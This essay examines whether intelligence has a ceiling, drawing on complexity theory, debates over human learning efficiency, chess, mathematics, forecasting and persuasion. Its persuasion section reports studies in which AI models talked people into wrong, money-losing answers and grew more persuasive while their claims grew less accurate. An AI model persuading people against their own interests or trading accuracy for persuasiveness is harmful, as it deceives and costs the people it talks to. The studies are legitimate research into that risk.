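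The proof uses a known minimum number of calculations for a different task, checking that none of several separate lists contains a repeated item. If the exponent for matrices were below 2.25, one could compress the calculations for many lists into a single one efficiently enough to break that minimum. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was more surprised by a proof of any exponent above 2 than by the value 2.25.

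The table applies this to grids of 1,024 by 1,024. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives the figures for the school method and Strassen's, and the third figure follows from the new theorem.

| Method or limit | Multiplications |
| --- | --- |
| School method | 1,073,741,824 |
| Strassen's method | 282,475,249 |
| Proved minimum | 2,965,821 |

Strassen's method uses about 95 times the proved minimum, but there may be no method that reaches the minimum at this size. The theorem determines the rate of growth for large grids, and OpenAI's result doesn't make current computers faster.

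The theorem also applies only to exact methods that work for all matrices. But approximate answers are often good enough for AI, and multiplying by a matrix with a special pattern, such as one that is mostly zeros, can take far less work.

The history of the problem shows that a limit on one method need not be a limit on the task. *Matrix Multiplication*, an online summary from August 2026, lists proofs that the technique behind the earlier records could not achieve an exponent below 2.3725 in its usual form, or below about 2.3078 in much broader versions. Those proofs were correct, but two months later a different technique reached 2.25.

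### Limits that are only conjectures

Nobody has proved anything as strong for most hard problems. A typical example is 3-SAT, which is like asking whether any guest list for a party meets many conditions of the form "Ann comes, or Bob doesn't, or Carla does". With n possible guests there are 2^n lists, so checking all the lists for 100 guests at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

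Faster hardware hardly helps with such a search. Each extra guest doubles the work, so the three-millionfold improvement in chip efficiency would allow only about 21 more guests. Adding all the energy of the Sun would raise this to about 70. A better method could help much more, and the table lists three conjectures about how good it could be. Each conjecture implies those above it.

| Conjecture | What it rules out | Status in late 2026 |
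| --- | --- | --- |
| P ≠ NP | Solving 3-SAT in time that grows only as a fixed power of its size | Open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis (1990) | Reducing the exponent from n to a smaller power, such as n^0.99 | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (1999) | Reducing the exponent below every fixed fraction of n | False |

P is the set of problems that a computer can solve quickly, in the sense of the first row, and NP is the set of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. A computer can check a guest list quickly, so 3-SAT is in NP. A fast method for solving 3-SAT would give fast methods for every other problem in NP. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) reports that most researchers think no such method exists, but decades of work haven't produced a proof.

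The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted on October 26, 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a faster algorithm found by AI. Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), although the complexity theorist Ryan Williams had long doubted it. Genewein and colleagues list the two results as candidate refutations. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as false. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a Lean check confirmed a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's bound, which still refutes the hypothesis.

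The new algorithms reduce the exponent from n to about

n × log log n / √(log n)

Ignoring constant factors and using logarithms to base 2, this saves nothing for 1,000 variables (the guests in the example). The exponent is 66 percent of n for 2^100 variables and 13 percent of n for 2^10,000 variables.

The constants make the algorithms even less practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's version beats the best earlier methods, for problems with as many conditions as variables. The original algorithm needs about 2^33,858 conditions and an improved version needs about 2^420, while the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin also proves that algorithms of the same general design can't help with unrestricted 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables.

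Most of the theory built on the hypothesis survives in a weaker form. Brunner and colleagues show that the older Satisfiability Hypothesis implies nearly the same limits. One example is finding a round trip that visits each of n towns once on a map whose roads never cross. The original hypothesis ruled out any method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √n, or n^0.5. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent that grows as n^0.49. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers other limits from an assumption about how hard it is to find groups of mutually connected points in a network.

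A conjectured limit on memory has also turned out to be wrong. Spektrum's *Bahnbrechender Beweis entkräftet bisherige Annahmen über Speicherplatz* describes how, in 2025, Williams overturned a 48-year-old belief that some calculations of t steps need memory almost proportional to t. He proved that memory roughly proportional to √t is always enough, so a calculation of a trillion steps might need around a million units of memory, ignoring smaller factors. A conjecture that has survived for decades is some evidence of a ceiling, but these cases show that it is much weaker evidence than a proof.

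### Worst cases and typical cases

All these results concern worst-case complexity, the time a method takes on the hardest problem of each size. Typical problems can be far easier. Programs that check chip designs routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables, because real designs have structure that lets the programs rule out most combinations early.

Even random problems vary greatly in difficulty. In 3-SAT, problems with few conditions per variable almost always have many solutions, while those with very many conditions usually contain a contradiction. The hardest random problems tend to have about 4.3 conditions per variable. For versions with longer conditions, *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Vyas and Williams, 2020) presents a method that is faster on random problems than any known method is in the worst case.

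Protein folding shows that an AI may handle most practical cases of a problem well even when the worst cases are very hard. Even in simplified models, finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. It helps that natural selection has favoured chains that fold reliably, and that related proteins provide patterns to learn from.

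Accepting an approximate answer is another way around a worst case, but it doesn't always work. Brunner and colleagues show that if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no method that beats the hypothesis's limit can reliably distinguish 3-SAT problems whose conditions can all hold from those in which some fixed fraction of them must fail.

Encryption depends on problems that are hard in typical cases, because a code that was only occasionally hard to break would be useless. A well-designed code may therefore be too hard for any intelligence that people could build to break, though nobody has proved this for the codes in everyday use. Even then, an attacker who wants to read the message doesn't have to break the code, since it may be easier to persuade someone to hand over the key.

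## Whether human ability is already close to the ceiling

Some researchers think people are already close to the ceiling on intelligence, if there is one, so AI could outperform us mainly by being faster and cheaper. Others accept that AI could think much better than we do but expect this to make little difference, because bodies, experiments and chance limit what anyone can achieve.

### A ball that is almost round

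François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks human intelligence is already near its ceiling. He defines intelligence as learning efficiency, and in a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls it a conversion ratio with a best possible value. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, since more polishing changes little once a ball is nearly spherical.

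A lamp also has a conversion ratio. If it turns 90 percent of its electricity into light, a better design can produce at most one-ninth more light from the same electricity. But a thousand such lamps give a thousand times as much light. Similarly, a mind that learned almost perfectly could still achieve far more with more data, more time to think, or more copies of itself.

Chollet's conclusion therefore requires that a best possible ratio exists, that humans are near it, and that speed, memory and copies don't count as intelligence.

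A best possible ratio exists once someone fixes the tasks and the starting assumptions. The usual candidate is Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable prediction method behind AIXI. Hector Zenil of King's College London uses a similar ideal, a system that makes flawless predictions wherever prediction is possible. He told Nautilus in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that humans can't be superintelligent by this definition. But we can know that an optimum exists without knowing how far below it we are.

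The evidence that human ability is close to the ceiling comes mostly from comparing people with AI. People score about 85 percent on the original ARC puzzles after seeing only a few examples of each. When the game-like puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 came out in 2026, Chollet said that even the best AI models scored below 1 percent, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. This shows that people were much better than those models at working out unfamiliar puzzles, but not that people were near the optimum.

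Differences between people count against the claim that human ability is already close to the ceiling. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) cites research on child prodigies, who perform like adult professionals before adolescence with far less training. If an ordinary person learned at 90 percent of the best possible efficiency, nobody could reach the same skill with less than 90 percent as much experience. Prodigies seem to need far less. Chollet could reply that only the best human learners are near the optimum, but a piano prodigy may learn chemistry no faster than an ordinary person.

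Sotala also points out that biology has limited human brains for reasons unrelated to the value of intelligence. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and neurons use a lot of energy and send slow signals. It would be a coincidence if these constraints stopped brains from improving at exactly the level where improvement stopped being useful. Sotala accepts that returns to intelligence may have been diminishing all along while still being large enough for evolution to favour more of it.

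### Speed, memory and copies

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether human intelligence is a natural ceiling, and his reasons are about hardware. Neurons fire up to about 200 times a second and send signals at around 30 metres per second, and a brain runs on 20 watts. A chip can run at two billion cycles per second, signals can travel at the speed of light, and a data centre can use 200 megawatts. In each case, the computer's figure is about ten million times the brain's.

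A ten-million-fold advantage in hardware doesn't make a machine ten million times as intelligent. A neuron does more each time it fires than a transistor does when it switches, and a data centre usually serves many users at once. Still, Legg's figures show that machines are free of several of the constraints on brains.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg, also argue from trends in computing. Each year, computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these increase effective compute about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10. If this continued for a decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold. They accept that intelligence might grow more slowly, because each further gain in capability might take exponentially more compute and current methods might reach their limits by the end of the decade.

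Even if AI stopped improving, today's systems would become much cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold per year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $244,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. A million copies of a system are more intelligent than one under the goal-based definition if they work together well enough to achieve goals that one copy can't, but not under Chollet's definition.

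Chollet replies that humans can get most of these advantages from external tools, such as notebooks and databases. Towell objects that a notebook stores information without helping anyone consider more of it at once. Someone can write down 500 variables but still has to think about a few at a time. Seven variables form 21 pairs, while 500 form 124,750, and some patterns may involve many variables together. Towell's example is protein folding. People tried for decades to solve it with notebooks and supercomputers but failed, and then AlphaFold predicted most structures well.

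Humans built AlphaFold as a tool, so Chollet could count it as further evidence for his view. But if human intelligence includes every AI that humans might build, the claim that it is near the ceiling is no longer a comparison between people and AI. If it includes only what people can do with notebooks and ordinary software, AlphaFold is good evidence that intelligence can go higher.

### Bodies and experiments

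The neuroscientist Konrad Körding argues in *Intelligence saturation* that the benefits of intelligence level off even if intelligence itself doesn't. An infinitely intelligent baseball player would still miss balls that are too fast or too far away for human arms to reach. Körding and the economist Ioana Marinescu apply the same idea to the economy. AI can write lesson plans and suggest drugs, but pupils benefit from a teacher in the room, and someone has to test the drugs on patients.

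A simple formula with this property is

output = 2 / (1/I + 1/P)

where I is the amount of intelligence and P is the amount of physical input, such as machines, laboratories and working hands.

| Intelligence | Output if P = 1 | Output if P = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 3.27 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 3.92 |

If the physical input P is fixed at 1, output stays below 2 no matter how much intelligence is added. Doubling P doubles this limit. Körding's argument therefore gives a ceiling only for a given stock of physical resources, and a more intelligent system may be able to increase that stock. One of his readers objects that if software is the main limit on robots, better AI will also increase the supply of physical labor.

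We also can't tell from the formula where humans are on the curve. That depends on how easily intelligence can replace physical inputs, which Körding says researchers should be measuring but aren't.

Chollet made a related argument in his 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion. He noted that IQ is only loosely related to success, and suggested that people's surroundings limit what they can do with their intelligence. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) replies that this argument is about how useful AI can be, not whether it can become more intelligent. That distinction doesn't hold under the goal-based definition, which measures intelligence by what an agent achieves.

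Better evidence comes from a long-term study of exceptionally able young people in the United States, which Sotala uses to check whether additional ability stops helping at the top of the human range. About 1 percent of the general population had earned patents. Among the top 1 percent in ability, the rate was 3.8 percent for the lowest quarter and 7.5 percent for the highest. It was 19 percent in a group selected for ability at the 1 in 10,000 level. These are correlations, and very able children may also get better schooling, but the patent rates show no sign of a plateau.

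Exceptional ability can look unimportant because so few people have it. In a population of a million, about 100 people would be at the 1-in-10,000 level, and 19 of them would have patents. About 10,000 people in the whole population would have one, so almost every patent holder would be less able than the top group, even though members of that group were 19 times as likely as average to earn a patent.

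The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system depends on knowledge it can get only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if this continues, a later model will surpass humans. This is a reasonable answer to doubts that AI will keep improving, but it doesn't address the need for observations. Sotala replies more directly that a learner can get a great deal of feedback from existing records. Chess players improve mainly by studying old games, guessing each move and then checking it. An AI could do the same with published experiments or recorded conversations, but it couldn't check its guesses about a drug that nobody has tried.

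Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* observed in July 2026 that most people still lived much as before, even though AI was beating them at a growing range of mental tasks. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance, while others suspect diminishing returns to intelligence itself. A few years of slow change is consistent with both explanations, and also with people needing time to reorganise their work around a new technology.

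OpenAI's Sam Altman expects increasing returns. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an article in Notes from the Circus, reports his claims that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources behind it, and that value grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises in equal steps. The article objects that nobody has shown intelligence comes in equal steps. Altman could avoid this problem by comparing value directly with resources, which economists could measure. Returns are increasing if ten times the resources produce more than ten times the value, and diminishing if they produce less.

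### Chess without a queen

How close human ability is to the ceiling may vary by domain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a similar point about AI in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue against placing AI on one line from animals through humans to superintelligence, because it is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others.

In chess, the best human players turned out to be well below the ceiling. Engines became good enough to beat all the elite grandmasters, even though these grandmasters draw more than half of their slow games against one another. Frequent draws show that two players are evenly matched, which can happen even when both are far from playing perfectly.

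Chess engines still can't overcome every disadvantage. A version of Leela Chess Zero trained to start without its queen regularly beats club players in fast games, because they make mistakes under pressure. But a strong player with plenty of time should be able to keep that advantage and win, however well the engine plays. If the engine gave up more pieces, a weaker player could do the same.

The size of the handicap a chess engine can overcome depends on its opponent. It can give up a queen and still beat a beginner easily, but it can't recover from any lost position against perfect play, even one only slightly worse than a draw. In other contests too, a clever plan may beat a much richer rival who is careless but fail against one who is careful.

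### An 87-year-old conjecture

Mathematics is a good test of whether thinking alone has reached its limit, because a proof needs no laboratory and involves no luck. In July 2026, Noahpinion reported that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

The conjecture is about rules that move points using only addition and multiplication. For example, one rule sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y), which bends the plane without changing any areas. Another rule of the same kind, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. The conjecture said that such an inverse always exists if a rule changes areas, or volumes in higher dimensions, by the same non-zero factor everywhere. The AI found a rule in three dimensions that meets this condition but has no such inverse.

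The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. People could therefore have recognised it at any time since the conjecture was posed in 1939, if they had thought of it. Many able mathematicians tried to settle the conjecture and failed, so human mathematics was some way below the ceiling.

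This does not entirely refute Chollet. The model had learned from far more mathematics than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may have succeeded despite learning less efficiently than a person. But how efficiently it learned does not matter to someone who wants to settle conjectures.

### Forecasting world events

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that chess engines are far ahead of humans, but think few important tasks are like chess. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reason that much of the error is irreducible because some of what happens is effectively chance, and they think good forecasters are already close to the limit this sets. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says their general view of AI still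 holds unless current trends break, for example because AI begins to improve itself.

One can calculate irreducible error for a common measure called the Brier score. In the version that Sotala uses, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.5. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, then

expected score = 2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)²

Suppose every event in a contest has an 80 percent chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 80 percent will score 0.32 on average, and one who always says 70 percent will score 0.34. The second forecaster is 0.02 from the best possible average, and greater intelligence cannot remove the remaining 0.32.

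But an event's probability depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose further research showed that two thirds of these events have a 95 percent chance and the other third a 50 percent chance. The average is still 80 percent, but a forecaster who could tell the two groups apart would score 0.23. Some of what looked like chance was ignorance, so the ceiling moves as people find better evidence.

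Sotala cites a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, in which lower scores were better. In the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead, and beat professional analysts who had classified information. By the end of the second year, they scored 0.07. Some of this improvement may have come from easier questions, but the differences between forecasters show that most people were well below the ceiling.

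Superforecasters owed much of their success to considering more possibilities. When one was asked whether tests would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, he first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years. He then listed several ways it could have got there, including contamination after death. According to research Sotala cites, people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps. Software can handle thousands of variables, but someone still has to work out how they affect one another.

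Research on expertise also suggests where better forecasts are possible. Weather forecasters and chess masters become very good because their domains have stable patterns and give quick, clear feedback. Stockbrokers and parole officers often perform poorly, sometimes because they never find out whether they were right. An AI could help there by learning from millions of old cases. Other events may be unpredictable for anyone. Tetlock found in an earlier study that experts did no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts.

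A domain can also become more predictable as methods improve. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. Sotala expects the behaviour of individuals to become more predictable too, since simple programs could already judge personality from Facebook "likes" slightly better than people's friends could.

AI forecasters have recently caught up with the best humans. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. Metaculus, the forecasting site that ran the comparison, uses a logarithmic score, so a 20-point lead on a yes-or-no question is like giving the right answer 61 percent when the other side gives it 50, while a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.13 percent. AFP reported in October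 2026 that AI systems had also taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before.

The tie is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it could also occur if AI were on its way past humans. The gap was already similarly small in spring 2026, so the bots' progress seems to have slowed after they caught up, which is slight evidence of a ceiling. The two sides may instead be staying level because the bots rely on the same news and published forecasts as the professionals.

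Combining the two sides' forecasts would help test whether either has reached the ceiling. Suppose two events happen, and one side had given them chances of 80 and 50 percent while the other had given them 50 and 80. Each side has an average Brier score of 0.29, but the average of their forecasts, 65 percent for each event, gets a better score of 0.245. If a combination reliably beats both sides, neither has reached the ceiling. If it doesn't, they may have reached it, or they may just be making the same mistakes.

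### Persuading people

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They stress self-interest because it is easy to change someone's mind when they have nothing to lose, but people are more careful when, for example, their savings are at risk.

In experiments from 2025, AI was often more persuasive than humans. Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leanings, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 percent of the cases where they weren't equally persuasive. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage.

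Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested something closer to the prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while a human or an AI tried to talk them into a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. The AI succeeded about 68 percent of the time and the humans about 60 percent, although the humans could earn a bonus for succeeding. By arguing for wrong answers, the AI cost people money, so it got them to act against their own interests.

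However, the sums were small, and the quiz-takers had little reason to be suspicious. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained ones. The experiment shows that AI can beat an average person at low-stakes persuasion, but it doesn't show whether AI could beat a professional fraudster.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and instructing it to use particular strategies increased it by as much as 27 percent. These methods worked largely by putting more information into the conversation, and they also made the models' claims less accurate. Gains of this size suggest that ordinary chatbots were well below the ceiling for persuasion in political conversations,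 but without trained human persuaders to compare them with, we can't say whether humans are also well below it.

The ceiling on persuasion depends partly on the listeners. If 60 out of 100 people would agree with any competent speaker and 30 would never agree, the best possible speaker can win over only ten more than a competent one. A system that talks to someone every day for a year might change that limit, but a single conversation can't show whether it would.

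### Small advantages in close contests

Changing the votes of ten people in a hundred would be more than enough to decide most elections. If 50.4 percent of voters support one of two candidates, the other can win by converting one in every hundred of those supporters. So a campaign could be very close to the ceiling of persuasion and still lose to a slightly more persuasive one.

Small advantages also add up over repeated contests. Suppose a trader wins 51 percent of even-money bets, and the rest is luck nobody could predict. After 100 bets, the trader has only about a 54 percent chance of being ahead. After 10,000 bets of the same size, the chance is about 98 percent.

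A long contest in which one mistake can be fatal has a similar effect. A chess player who makes a losing mistake on 1 percent of moves will make at least one in about 39 percent of 50-move games. A player who makes one on 0.1 percent of moves will do so in about 5 percent of those games, even though the two players look almost equal when measured by their share of correct moves, 99 and 99.9 percent.

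The same gain may matter much less where there is no rival. A doctor who improves from 98 to 99 percent correct diagnoses makes half as many errors, but that helps only one more patient in a hundred.
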